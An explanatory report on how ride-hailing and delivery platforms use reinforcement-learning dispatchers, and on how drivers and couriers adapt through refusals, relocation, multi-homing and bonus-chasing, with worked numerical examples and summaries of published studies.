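# Optimizing how work is allocated when workers adapt to the rules

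## How platforms allocate work and why workers' reactions matter

Ride-hailing and delivery platforms connect customers who want a trip or a delivery with people who carry it out, usually in their own vehicles and at hours they choose. Uber and Lyft are the best-known ride-hailing firms in the United States, DiDi and Grab are large in Asia, and DoorDash delivers restaurant meals. This report uses "worker" for both drivers, who carry passengers, and couriers, who carry deliveries. Software picks a worker for each job using a rule called the dispatch policy, which often comes from computer analysis of past trips.

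Workers also learn which jobs tend to come at which times and places, and they change when they log on, where they wait and what they accept. Those changes alter the records the platform uses to build its next policy, and they can undo an improvement that looked solid in testing. Economics, operations research and machine learning all study how to allocate work well under these conditions.

### From request to payment

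A rider opens the app, enters a destination and sees an estimated time of arrival and a price set by an algorithm. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026) found that Uber and Lyft showed different people very different prices for identical trips. If the rider goes ahead, the request joins a pool of open requests.

In its early days, Uber sent each request straight to the closest free car. The large platforms now wait a few seconds and match requests in batches. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023), an account of Lyft's dispatcher written mostly by Lyft engineers, explains why with a small example. Driver A is three minutes from the first rider and Driver B is two minutes away. A minute later a second rider appears, five minutes from B and ten from A. If the platform has already sent B to the first rider, A must pick up the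 second, and the two pickups take 12 minutes in total. If it waits for the second request, it can send A to the first rider and B to the second, which takes eight. Uber's *Matching riders with drivers* uses a near-identical example. In a real batch, the platform scores every feasible pair of rider and driver, then computes the set of pairs with the highest total score in which nobody appears twice.

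The chosen driver receives a job offer on screen and may accept it, decline it or let it lapse. Under the system described in Uber's *More transparency with Upfront Fares* (2025), the driver sees the estimated fare and the pickup and drop-off points before deciding. At Lyft, according to *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2026), the driver has a fixed window of perhaps ten or twenty seconds to respond and can't receive another request during that time. If the driver refuses, the request goes back to the pool, and each refusal adds a delay of about ten seconds, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *A Matching Mechanism to Reduce Uber/Lyft Customer Wait, Improve Revenue*. A rider at an airport who wants a short, cheap trip can therefore lose two minutes while the first twelve drivers in the queue turn it down, and many riders cancel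 at that point.

Drivers often refuse ride requests. To match Lyft's data, Ekbatani and colleagues simulated four types of driver. Three groups, each 30 percent of the total, accept a ride of middling appeal with probability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 respectively, and the remaining 10 percent accept it with probability 0.1, so drivers accept 55 percent of such rides overall. Platforms can respond by sending the same request to several drivers at once, which *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft I* (2026) describes as increasingly common. They can also assign each trip to a driver who generally cannot decline it without a penalty. *The Design of Centralized Matching Systems on Two-Sided Platforms* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) cites Grab, and DiDi for short trips, as examples.

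After the trip, the platform and the driver share the fare. In Britain, Uber long took a fixed commission, first 20 percent and later 25. In 2023 it began to set the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, used data-protection law to obtain the records of 258 British drivers. They found that Uber's mean share had stayed at 25 percent, but its median share had risen to 29 percent, and on some trips it took more than half the fare. In the United States, *FairFare* (2025) pooled 76,625 rides from 45 drivers. The average customer paid $24.71. The driver received $13.60 of this in base pay and $2.82 in tips, while $7.44, or 30 percent, went to fees. Both groups of drivers came forward through labour organizers, so the figures may not hold for the whole workforce.

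Pay per trip is a poor guide to pay per hour, because Uber pays nothing for waiting. Between 2020 and 2024, the British drivers averaged £29.46 an hour counting only the time from accepting a trip to drop-off. Counting all the time they were logged in and available, they averaged £15.98, before fuel, insurance and maintenance. Workers therefore care a lot about utilization, the share of logged-in time they spend carrying a passenger or an order. The platform's interest is different, because a large pool of idle drivers shortens riders' waits and costs the company no wages.

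### What each side controls

The platform's most obvious tools are matching and pay. It can also offer bonuses, such as surge pay, which is extra money for workers when requests outnumber the workers available, either as a multiple of the fare or as a fixed sum. *Driver Surge Maps for Supply Rebalancing with Downstream Matching* (2026) treats a map of bonuses by zone as a way to move idle drivers around a city, and notes that bonuses affect both where drivers go and which trips they accept.

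Platforms also influence workers' choices by controlling what information they see. Uber has offered higher-status drivers a look at a trip's duration and direction before they accept it, provided they accept at least 85 percent of requests. These drivers can therefore use the information to decline at most 15 percent of requests. Platforms also decide who may open an account and who may keep it.

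Workers decide when to work, where to wait, which offers to take and which apps to have open. Many multi-home, meaning they work for several platforms at once or alternate between them. A courier running two apps may let an offer on one lapse because a better offer has just come up on the other, and the first platform will record the refusal but not the reason.

Each side has to guess at the other's reasons. Uber has told drivers that their acceptance rate affects whether they see extra trip details, but otherwise has no effect on the trips they receive. Many drivers doubt it. One driver who met with Binns and colleagues described wondering, after two refusals and a quiet spell, "Is the system trying to ignore me?" The next job then looks worth taking even if it doesn't suit the driver. The belief about the rule changed what the driver did, whether or not it was true.

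### Weather, and people who study the rule

A policy is a rule that links each situation to an action. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good policy from experience. The computer acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and shifts towards actions that bring more reward over the long run. In Lyft's system, the situation is a driver's place and time, together with nearby supply and demand. The action is to give the driver a request or leave the driver idle, and the reward is the money the driver earns, which is zero for idling. Because future rewards count too, a modest fare into a busy district can be worth more than a good fare into an empty one.

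Reinforcement learning learns from samples, so nobody has to specify in advance how the city works. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) treats this as the main difference from dynamic programming, an older method that needs the laws of the environment beforehand. The samples have usually been easy to get. Rawat observes that reinforcement learning researchers have mostly worked with simulators that they own and can run millions of times, while economists study people who make choices and self-select. A dispatcher using reinforcement learning in a real city has to learn from the kind of data economists work with.

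Those methods handle factors like rain well. Rain raises demand and slows traffic, and a policy can come to allow for both. The platform's policy doesn't affect the rain, so last year's wet evenings remain good evidence about next year's. Drivers' behavior last year is weaker evidence, because they were responding to the policy in place at the time.

Azagirre and colleagues set out to handle mostly changes of the first sort, such as the pandemic, stimulus payments and jumps in fuel prices. In their model, a driver who gets a trip ends up at its destination, apart from some chance of a cancellation. The system updates its estimates continuously, so it will adjust to a change in drivers' habits after it happens, but it doesn't predict that a new matching rule will cause such a change.

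The Lyft simulation shows how much drivers' reactions can matter. Sending each request to as many as three drivers, and giving the trip to the first who accepted, cut the average time to a match from about 43 seconds to about 39 and produced more matches. Those runs assumed that drivers' willingness to accept stayed fixed. Ekbatani and colleagues then tested what would happen if drivers grew tired of accepting trips that went to somebody else and accepted less often. The gain survived drops in acceptance rates of up to about a fifth, but largely disappeared when they fell by about two fifths. The simulation can't be used to predict how far acceptance would fall after a real launch, because the researchers set that drop themselves.

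### Two zones

In economics, a worker's best response is the behaviour that serves that worker best, given the policy and what the other workers do. In an equilibrium, everyone is already giving a best response, so nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone.

In a made-up city, 60 drivers serve two zones. Riders spend $1,200 an hour on trips in the centre and $600 in the suburb. Drivers keep the whole fare, those in the same zone share its trips evenly, and there are enough of them to serve every request. At first, 30 drivers work in each zone. The platform sees from its records that drivers in the centre earn twice as much, and marks the centre as lucrative on every driver's map.

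| Drivers in centre / suburb | Hourly earnings in centre | Hourly earnings in suburb |
|---|---|---|
| 30 / 30 | $40 | $20 |
| 40 / 20 | $30 | $30 |
| 50 / 10 | $24 | $60 |

In the first row, a driver in the suburb does best by moving to the centre. Each arrival lowers what drivers in the centre earn, and the movement stops with 40 drivers in the centre and 20 in the suburb, where both zones pay $30 and a driver who switched would earn a little less. If too many move at once, as in the last row, some have reason to come back. The map was accurate when the platform drew it, but drivers made it wrong by acting on it. The 60 drivers still share $1,800, so they earn no more as a group, but riders now have more cars nearby in the centre and fewer in the suburb.

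To keep 30 drivers in the suburb, the platform would have to pay each of them a bonus of $20 an hour, equal to the original gap. The bonuses would total $600 an hour, as much as the suburb's riders pay in fares. Real drivers cannot cross a city for free or see each other's earnings, so they adjust more slowly and less precisely than in the table. They also change how many hours they work, which is one reason their hourly earnings can fall back towards their old level after a fare rise.

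### Self-interest, loopholes and fraud

People in the industry use "gaming" for very different kinds of behaviour, most of which is ordinary self-interest within the rules. For example, one London driver, whose platform allows refusals, told Zhang and colleagues "We are picky" and admitted to ignoring short trips in the hope of an airport run.

That can still leave people worse off, including drivers. Zhang and colleagues used a Singapore taxi operator's records to build a model in which drivers consider where a trip will leave them, then simulated a switch from free choice to automatic assignment. Average earnings rose because drivers spent less time without passengers. In the free-choice equilibrium, each refusal made sense given what everyone else was doing, but together the refusals lowered drivers' earnings. This result is simulated, though, and earnings don't capture the value of being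 able to refuse a trip when tired or when a district feels unsafe.

Workers can also exploit a flaw in the rule. In 2020 couriers for Amazon Flex, the company's app for freelance deliveries, noticed smartphones hanging in trees outside Whole Foods shops and delivery stations around Chicago. Bloomberg's *Amazon Drivers Say Smartphones-In-Trees Scheme Has Been Thwarted* explains that offers favoured the phone closest to the door, and that the phones in the trees shared their offers with the phones of couriers waiting nearby. The scheme worked because Amazon treated a phone's location as the courier's location. Within days of the first press report, couriers several miles away were getting work again. Amazon would not say what it had done. A person familiar with the system told Bloomberg that a few lines of code could create a dead zone around each shop, but this would slow the deliveries that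 the rule was meant to speed up.

Some people go further and commit fraud by giving the platform false information. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Members Of Conspiracy To Steal More Than $2.5 Million From DoorDash Sentenced*, five people set up false customer and courier accounts, used insider access to assign orders between them, and made DoorDash pay for the same order hundreds of times without delivering any food. CBS News' *Who's really at your door?* (2026) found a milder and probably more widespread form in California, where couriers work on rented or stolen accounts to get past background checks. These deliveries are real, but the history on an account may belong to more than one person, which is a problem for any policy that learns from individual histories.

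Fraud, exploiting a loophole and being picky about jobs can overlap. A courier who hangs a phone in a tree is misreporting their location, even if they then make the delivery. The differences still matter because fraud calls for identity checks and prosecutors, a loophole calls for a better measurement, and a picky driver may only need a better offer. If a platform treats every refusal as abuse, it will punish workers for refusals that show which jobs pay too little.

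Most of the work therefore concerns ordinary self-interest and follows a natural order. The platform builds a dispatcher, finds out how individual workers respond to it, and includes that response in the objective. It retrains the dispatcher, partly on what each worker has accepted before, while the workers are learning too. It sets pay and queue rules that make accepting worthwhile for workers, and decides how much to tell them about those rules. It also has to account for workers who act together. It can measure whether the policy improved anything only after all the workers have adjusted. It may then have to ask whether it chose the right objective, because the policy can change the very thing it is supposed to improve.

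## Building the dispatcher: what deployed learning systems compute

DiDi and Lyft have each published a fairly full account of a dispatcher that learns from live trips. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes the system that DiDi launched in one of its large international markets in late December 2021. Azagirre and colleagues (2023) describe the system that Lyft switched on across all its regions at about the same time. Each paper calls its system the first of its kind. The DiDi paper's seven authors all worked for DiDi, and 17 of the Lyft paper's 18 authors were current or former Lyft employees. Zhiwei Qin co-wrote both papers, and the two systems are closely related.

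Each system estimates what a driver's current position is worth and uses that estimate to score the possible pairings in each batch.

### What a place is worth

The estimate is called the value function. It is the amount a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn from then on. Azagirre and colleagues illustrate it with two drivers who log on in Oakland, California, at 7 a.m. One earns $300 before logging off. The other takes fewer trips or goes home early, and earns $150. The value of being in Oakland at 7 a.m. is the average of the two, $225.

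DiDi stores one value for each small cell of the city map, and these values change during the day. Lyft computes each value from overlapping pieces, such as map squares, blocks of time and vehicle types, so that the value for a street with few trips can use data from the surrounding area. Lyft's engineers considered neural networks but thought them too opaque to run in real time in such a critical system.

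Neither company waits until the end of a shift to find out what a driver earned. Both use temporal-difference learning, which corrects an estimate as soon as a later estimate is available. Suppose the platform matches a driver in zone s with a trip that pays r and ends in zone s′. The basic update is:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

V is the value function. The learning rate, α, sets how far one trip can move the estimate, and the discount factor, γ, makes later earnings count slightly less than immediate ones. Lyft discounts more heavily for longer trips.

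Suppose a driver in a zone valued at $14 gets a $12 trip to a zone valued at $20. The fare plus the destination's value is $32, which is $18 more than the starting zone's estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting, the starting zone's value rises by a tenth of the difference, to $15.80. When a driver sits idle, there is no fare, and discounting lowers the zone's value slightly. After enough of these updates, a zone has a high value if it tends to lead to good fares or to other high-value zones. On Lyft's maps of San Francisco, only the downtown area has high values at night, while on a weekday morning high values spread over much of the Bay Area.

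A trip that the platform assigns may never happen, because the driver can decline it and either side can cancel. DiDi allows for this with a probability of completion, p:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ p(r + γV(s′)) + (1 − p)γV(s) − V(s) ]

If p is one half in the example above, the expected figure is halfway between $32 and $14, or $23, and the zone's value rises only to $14.90. DiDi estimates the probability with a classifier, a model it trained on many past orders to predict which pairings end in a completed trip.

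DiDi makes this update before anyone knows whether the trip will go ahead. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues explain that learning from actual outcomes would need a fast and reliable feed of what happened to each order, which was hard to provide at DiDi's scale. The value function instead learns from the classifier's predictions of whether trips will be completed. If drivers in one district started refusing more trips, the values there wouldn't reflect it until someone updated the classifier.

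As a partial remedy, the designers wrote a routine to check the citywide completion rate every minute and adjust how unlikely a pairing had to be before the system rejected it. The routine worked in simulation, but DiDi couldn't deploy it at scale, again because the live feedback wasn't available.

### Scoring a driver and a request

With the values in hand, the platform can ask how much a trip would add to what the driver would otherwise expect to earn. Without discounting, the score is:

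score = p × (fare + value of destination − value of current zone)

The table applies this to a driver who is standing in a zone worth $14 and could take either of two requests.

| | Fare | Value of destination | Score if drivers always accept | Score if drivers decline request 1 half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | $12 | $20 | 12 + 20 − 14 = 18 | 9 |
| Request 2 | $15 | $10 | 15 + 10 − 14 = 11 | 11 |

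A rule that looks only at the fare picks request 2. The value-based rule picks request 1, because ending up in a zone worth $10 more outweighs a fare that is $3 lower. But if drivers decline request 1 half the time, its score falls to 9 and the rule picks request 2. The switch happens when the acceptance rate drops below 11/18, or about 61 percent. Drivers who dislike low fares can therefore end up with the $15 trip if enough of them turn down trips like the $12 one.

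DiDi's actual formula rescales the fare and the change in value so that each lies between 0 and 1, gives each a weight, and subtracts a penalty for things like a long drive to the pickup. The engineers tuned the weights in a simulator. In one city, the weight on the fare fell from 0.43 at the start of the day to 0.008 at the end. The fare gets more weight early because the system has data on few trips in those hours, so its values are still poor. DiDi also replaces each fare with a running average of recent fares from the same cell to stop a temporary promotion from distorting the values, though drivers may still respond to the promotion.

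### Matching everyone at once

A real platform has to match many drivers and requests at once. DiDi solves this matching problem every two seconds with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from the 1950s for finding the set of pairs with the highest total score. It updates the values separately, every ten seconds.

Adding a second driver to the example shows which part of the score decides who gets which trip. Driver A is still in the zone worth $14, and driver B is in a zone worth $8. If everyone always accepts, B's scores are 24 for request 1 and 17 for request 2. Giving A request 1 and B request 2 produces a total score of 18 + 17 = 35. Swapping the requests produces the same total, 11 + 24 = 35.

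The totals tie because both add the same two fares and destination values and subtract the same two starting-zone values. In this simple form, the value function helps decide which requests to serve when drivers are scarce and which drivers to use when requests are scarce, but it gives no reason to prefer one pairing over the other. That choice depends on pickup distance and acceptance. If A accepts request 1 only half the time while B always accepts it, the totals become 26 and 35, and B gets request 1. So the acceptance estimate, which looks like a minor correction in the formula, can matter a great deal to an individual driver.

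### What the companies measured

DiDi tested a limited version of its system against a standard short-sighted matcher for two weeks in five cities, switching between the two every three hours. Total driver income, averaged across cities and weighted by number of requests, was 1.3 percent higher under the new system, and the completion rate was 0.4 percent higher. Income rose by 2.0 percent in one large city but fell by 0.7 percent in one of the two smallest. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that supply and demand are so sparse in small cities that simple matching already does well there.

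They also report an improvement of about 5.3 percent after the full launch in one city, measured by comparing the city's trend with a weighted average of other cities that kept the old method. The figure covers an undisclosed mix of performance measures, so it doesn't show that driver income rose 5.3 percent. They calculated it after the system had been running only briefly.

Lyft ran a month-long switchback experiment, turning the new policy on and off for whole markets in alternating periods. With the policy on, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13 percent, rider cancellations fell by 3 percent, and five-star ratings rose by 1 percent. Azagirre and colleagues used Lyft's internal models to estimate the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. They say that drivers gained better earning opportunities, but don't quantify the gain.

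Both companies chose their own measures and compared the new system with their own earlier one, so outside confirmation would be useful. The gains are still believable, partly because they are modest and partly because DiDi published results from a city where its system did worse. They mostly reflect better matching by the platform before drivers had time to change their habits. A driver who worked a full day in either test would have worked under both policies, with no obvious way to tell which was running.

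### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Uber now uses the same basic approach. *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance*, an Uber engineering post from July 2025, describes a value function used in more than 400 cities. A neural network estimates the value from the driver's time and place, and Uber retrains the network every week. The training data include drivers' idle periods, recorded as zero earnings, which lowers the estimated value of places where drivers are often left idle after a trip. In switchback experiments, driver earnings rose by 0.52 percent and rider cancellations fell by 2.2 percent. Engineers compare the network's estimates with what drivers went on to earn, and the matching software automatically gives the estimates less weight when the two diverge. The post gives "behavioral drifts" as one reason a realistic simulator is hard to build.

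DiDi has put much of its recent effort into deciding how long a request should wait for a better match. In *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach for Micro-View Order-Dispatching*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain that DiDi used to do this in two stages. One model predicted the best moment to match each pair and held back those that should wait, then a separate algorithm matched the remaining pairs. They proposed a single neural network that picks pairs one at a time and decides when to stop and wait for the next batch. *GenMatch* (2026) also replaces the separate stages with one model. DiDi tested it against its existing pipeline on live traffic in three cities for 14 days.

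Other DiDi engineers kept the two stages and improved the first. *EXHOLD* (2026) replaces hand-written thresholds with a learned policy that decides whether to hold a pair back and for how long. *ALIGN-HOLD* (2026) uses the deployed version of EXHOLD as the control in a 28-day experiment in five Brazilian cities, covering roughly 100,000 requests a day in June 2026. EXHOLD uses a hand-written reward that combines several goals, while ALIGN-HOLD is guided by a learned reward model. Both experiments track how often drivers accept and how often they cancel after accepting, so the results include drivers' reactions, at least over a few weeks.

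Food delivery adds the restaurant as a third party and lets one courier carry several orders at once. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation*, by Wu, Hou and Xie of DoorDash (2026), describes a deployed system with a deliberately narrow job. DoorDash's existing optimizer still assigns orders to couriers. About every 20 seconds, the learned policy picks a multiplier from 0.8 to 1.2 for each restaurant and applies it to the weight the optimizer puts on speed. A lower multiplier makes it more attractive to give one courier several orders.

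The policy's inputs are the number of outstanding deliveries, how long couriers are waiting at the restaurant, and how scarce couriers are nearby. Its reward falls with the time from order to doorstep and with the time couriers spend beyond what a direct trip would take. To get training data, DoorDash first chose the multipliers at random in a small sample of regions for about two days. It then spent another two days mixing random choices with those of a first version of the policy. This is better evidence than ordinary records, which contain only the choices the old policy made.

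A two-week test across about 4,000 regions showed small gains. The share of deliveries that couriers carried with others rose by half a percentage point, from about 47.5 percent. Couriers' active time per delivery fell by 1.3 seconds out of more than 19 minutes, and their wait at the restaurant fell by 0.9 seconds. Delivery times for customers showed no clear change. These savings can still add up for a company of DoorDash's size. The published results don't include couriers' pay or how often they accepted offers.

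The reward counts a courier's time from acceptance and the customer's time from the order, so if three couriers decline before a fourth accepts, their refusals affect the reward only by making the delivery slower. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy's reliability "heavily depends on the stability of marketplace dynamics after deployment."

Research on couriers who can work for competing platforms is further from deployment. *Partially Observable Learning for Multi-Platform Dispatch Optimization* (2026) builds a simulator from eight days of orders on Meituan, a large Chinese delivery platform, and divides the orders at random among several imaginary platforms. The simulated couriers reject orders with a probability taken from an earlier study of courier behaviour.

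### Offering one trip to several drivers

All the ride-hailing scores above assume that one driver sees each offer. A platform that notifies several drivers at once needs a rule for who gets the trip if more than one accepts. The earlier Lyft results came from first-accept, which gives the trip to whoever accepts first. Ekbatani and colleagues compare it with best-accept, under which the platform waits for the replies and gives the trip to the accepting driver with the highest score.

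The choice of rule changes whom the platform should notify. Suppose a nearby driver has a score of 10 and accepts 80 percent of the time, while a distant driver has a score of 2 and accepts 90 percent of the time. Notifying only the nearby driver gives an average score of 8. Notifying both raises the chance of a match from 80 to 98 percent. The average score then rises to 8.36 under best-accept but drops to about 5.5 under first-accept, because when both want the trip, the distant driver is as likely as the nearby one to answer first.

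Finding the best groups of drivers to notify is computationally hard. *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft I* proves this even for a case with only two identical riders, and offers a fast approximate method that always achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible total. In the Lyft simulation, the exact solution often did worse than the approximate one over the full run, because in each round it used up well-placed drivers who would have been more useful a minute later.

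Ekbatani and colleagues tried 56 combinations of algorithm and settings. Best-accept produced better matches in all of them but took about a second longer on average, and first-accept completed more matches in 54. Most of the benefit came from notifying up to three drivers, and a fourth or fifth added little. Notifying several drivers worked better than making single offers, even when the single offers used perfect knowledge of each driver's acceptance rate and the multiple offers used only one average for all drivers.

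These results come from replaying 25 minutes of a weekday afternoon in one American metropolitan area, using a simple distance score in place of Lyft's own. They justify a live test but can't replace one. Under first-accept, drivers compete to respond first, and Ekbatani and colleagues warn that they may press accept before reading the details and cancel afterwards. The simulation doesn't capture this because its drivers respond after a random delay and never cancel.

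### One average driver

The worker appears in these equations through the probability p and the value function. The value function treats all drivers in the same place at the same time as interchangeable, apart from details such as the type of car. According to Yue and colleagues, most reinforcement learning research on ride-hailing makes this assumption.

An average can mislead even when it is accurate. In the earlier example, suppose half the drivers plan to keep working and the other half are about to go home. Those who are staying always accept request 1, since they will benefit from the better zone. Those who are leaving don't care what the next zone is worth, so they turn down $12 and hold out for $15. The acceptance rate in the platform's records is 50 percent, and a model that predicts 50 percent fits those records perfectly but is wrong about every driver. With this model, the platform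 offers a driver who is staying request 2, which has a score of 11, even though the driver would have accepted request 1, which was worth 18.

More detailed predictions would help here. *ProfiLLM* (2026) uses language models to build profiles of DiDi's users, in order to predict acceptances and cancellations more accurately, and DiDi has evaluated it on dispatching in three Brazilian cities. But with individual predictions, a driver's past refusals affect their future offers. Ekbatani and colleagues give fairness as one reason to use the same acceptance rate for everyone, since dispatch then doesn't depend on personal history.

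Better prediction doesn't fix the larger problem that p describes how drivers responded to offers made under earlier policies. When the optimizer compares two ways of matching, it treats p as a fixed fact about the driver and the trip, like the distance to the pickup. The formula doesn't account for p falling because the new policy sends drivers more $12 trips than they are used to. DiDi's version also combines drivers' refusals and passengers' cancellations in p, so a drop wouldn't show whether drivers or passengers had changed their behavior.

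The value function has the same weakness. It averages over where drivers chose to wait, what they declined and when they went home under the policy in force at the time. As in the two-zone city, a zone worth $20 will no longer be worth that much once more drivers wait there, and the updates reflect the change only afterwards. To anticipate the change, a platform would need to know how drivers respond when the offers change, and it can't learn that from an acceptance rate alone.

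## Finding out how individual workers respond

A platform can see from its acceptance rates how often workers refuse jobs, but not why they refuse or what they do instead. Researchers have tried to find out by interviewing drivers, reading their forums, giving them hypothetical choices, and tracking their cars and earnings.

*Hands on the Wheel* (Möhlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) combined interviews with Uber drivers and posts from a drivers' forum. It found drivers guessing at how the system works, resisting it, gaming it and switching to other platforms. *Algorithmic Management of Work on Online Labor Platforms* (Möhlmann, Zalmanson and colleagues, 2021) supplemented the drivers' accounts with interviews with Uber executives and engineers. Such research is good at revealing behaviour that a platform hadn't thought to look for, but it can't establish how common the behaviour is, partly because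 people who post on forums may be unusually skilled or angry.

### Declining and cancelling

Workers earn more by declining a job when a better one is likely to come along soon. Suppose a driver can earn $9 for a 30-minute trip, and the next trip will probably pay $12 for the same time. Accepting the first trip earns $18 an hour. Declining it and waiting five minutes for the second earns about $20.60 an hour, including the wait. Declining earns more only if the wait is under ten minutes, so the driver has to guess waits well.

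Drivers also cancel trips they have already accepted, sometimes because they had to accept to learn more. In the mid-2010s, Uber drivers saw where a rider was but not where the rider was going. According to Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2018), in *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, some drivers phoned the rider to ask, then cancelled if the trip wasn't worth their time. Uber's guidelines prohibited this. Experienced drivers also learned to cancel when they suspected that the rider wouldn't turn up. Both kinds of cancellation appear in the logs as a driver cancelling before pickup, and the platform would need call records or the rider's location to tell them apart.

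Solman (2017), in *How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing*, reported that some drivers accepted the first passenger on a shared UberPOOL ride and then logged off to avoid a detour for a second. Others ignored pool requests altogether, and one forum member claimed that the requests stopped after two or three days of this. If that's true, Uber gave the driver what they wanted, and their acceptance rate would then have improved because Uber had stopped sending the trips they refused.

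Cook and colleagues, one of whom worked for Uber, used the company's records to study 120,223 Chicago drivers between January 2015 and March 2017. Drivers with fewer than 100 completed trips earned about 10 percent less in hours when they refused a request than in other hours at similar times and places. Among drivers with more than 2,500 trips, the gap was about 4 percent. The equivalent gap for cancellations was about 7.5 percent in the first group and 2 percent in the second.

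These gaps don't show that the refusals were mistakes. Drivers tend to refuse poor requests, and an hour that brings a poor request was probably going to be worse anyway. Judging a refusal would require knowing how the same hour would have gone if the driver had accepted. The gaps do narrow with experience, which suggests that drivers get better at judging what to turn down.

### Learning with experience

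Uber paid all these drivers by the same formula, with no raises for long service. Experienced drivers still earned more per hour, as the table shows.

| Trips completed | Extra hourly earnings, compared with drivers on their first 100 trips | Same comparison, for drivers working at the same times and in the same areas |
|---|---|---|
| 100–500 | 5% | 3% |
| 500–1,000 | 8% | 5% |
| 1,000–2,500 | 10% | 6% |
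| Over 2,500 | 14% | 9% |

Adjusting for the hour of the week barely changed the 14 percent figure, while adjusting for location accounted for nearly all of the drop to 9 percent, so drivers seem to gain more from learning where to work than when. Cook and colleagues found nearly the same curve among drivers who all went on to complete at least 1,000 trips, so the pattern probably didn't arise because weaker drivers quit.

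In the United States, 68 percent of new drivers stopped driving for Uber within six months. A platform with that much turnover always has many beginners, and a recruitment drive can change its average acceptance rate even if no driver behaves differently. A new dispatch policy also makes some of experienced drivers' knowledge out of date, and a test lasting a few weeks may end before they learn what works under the new policy.

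### Choosing hours and places

Workers who work few hours can choose the best-paying ones. When the researchers adjusted the Chicago data only for age, people who drove more than 30 hours a week earned 9 percent more per hour than those who drove fewer than 10. When the researchers adjusted for trips completed, the frequent drivers earned 7 percent less, probably because they also had to work the slow hours.

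Economists have long disagreed about whether drivers go home once they have earned enough for the day. If they do, raising pay could shorten their shifts. Camerer and colleagues in 1997 and Farber in 2005 reached opposite conclusions from the same New York taxi records, which did not include the drivers' own targets. For *Understanding working time and relocation choices of ridehailing drivers* (2024), Tu, Khaloei and colleagues surveyed 200 drivers at Seattle's airport in 2021 about their targets. They also asked whether drivers would stop working on hypothetical days when they had reached between 40 and 160 percent of their usual earnings or hours. Drivers showed little sign of stopping at an earnings target, even when they said they had one. Those with a target for hours were more likely to stop when they reached it.

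Drivers also choose whether to follow the app's advice about where to wait. Ashkrof, Correia and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relocation Behaviour of Ride-sourcing Drivers*, asked 576 American drivers to imagine that they had just dropped off a passenger. They could stay nearby, drive to an area with surge pay, drive to an area the app marked as busy, or go wherever they thought best. For each extra minute of driving, an area had to offer about 11 cents more in surge pay to be equally attractive. Drivers in their first year and drivers who had already completed several trips that day were more inclined to follow the app.

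Experienced drivers can have good reasons to ignore a surge. It may end before they arrive, and in earlier interviews some said they suspected the platform of using the map to move them around. Ashkrof and colleagues also tested a bonus that drivers would receive just for driving to a busy area. They report that drivers gave a dollar of this bonus about 60 percent more weight than a dollar of surge pay, which depends on finding a passenger. But that estimate comes from a model that leaves out drivers' personal characteristics. When the researchers included them, the difference fell to about 7 percent, so the 60 percent figure is a weak basis for setting pay.

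The answers were also about imaginary trips, and the models predicted them only slightly better than chance. The researchers recruited drivers through a survey company and discarded 176 of the 752 completed responses for poor quality. Tu and colleagues switched to in-person interviews partly because many of their online respondents didn't seem to be real drivers.

A platform can check the survey results against its own location records. A driver chasing surge pay heads for the zone without a passenger soon after the surge starts, while one ignoring it stays put or drives elsewhere. But many drivers work close to home, so a driver heading for a surge zone may simply live there. Comparing the same driver's movements at the same hour on days with and without a surge would help distinguish the two explanations.

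### Working up to a bonus

Platforms often pay a bonus for completing a set number of jobs. Suppose a courier earns $6 per delivery, plus $60 for reaching 40 deliveries in a week. The fortieth delivery pays $66 and the forty-first only $6. A courier with 38 deliveries on the last evening of the week has a strong reason to accept almost any job, and much less reason to continue after two more.

This should appear in the logs as an unusually large number of couriers finishing the week at or just above 40 deliveries. Refusals should fall just before the threshold, and more couriers should log off just after it. But some of them may also have reached their usual number of hours by then, as in the Seattle survey. If the platform moves the threshold to 45 for a randomly chosen group and their stopping point moves too, the bonus is the more likely explanation.

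*A General Framework for Budgeted Threshold Incentives on Request* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meituan sets bonus targets from the recent deliveries of couriers with similar histories. If a courier would reach the target anyway, the bonus produces no extra work, and if the target is far out of reach, the courier ignores it. Meituan therefore tries to set the target slightly above each group's usual total. Cook and colleagues report that Uber also based drivers' targets on how much they had recently driven, though incentives of all kinds made up less than 9 percent of hourly earnings in their data.

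Measuring the response to each bonus takes a long time. Meituan's researchers calculate that testing nine bonuses on five groups of couriers, with 512 couriers per group each week and 1,024 observations for each bonus in each group, would take 18 weeks, which is too slow for a holiday promotion. They propose combining a pilot of one to four weeks with older records of couriers who had no bonus. They tested this mostly on simulated responses, so the results don't show how much extra work real couriers would do.

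For some workers, the extra effort means very long days. *When apps are gamified, workers rarely win* (Ilagan, 2024) draws on interviews with dozens of Philippine drivers and couriers. One courier made 22 deliveries in a day and earned 1,592 pesos, including a 200-peso bonus for the number of trips. Couriers who earned more than the minimum wage complained of working 12 to 15 hours to do it. A platform that looks only at completed deliveries would judge the bonus a success without taking those hours into account.

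### Working for several platforms

Multi-homing, or working for several platforms at once, can shorten a worker's wait between jobs and let them choose the better of two offers. In one platform's records, it looks like ordinary refusals or time offline. Cook and colleagues couldn't identify which Uber drivers did it, even with Uber's own data.

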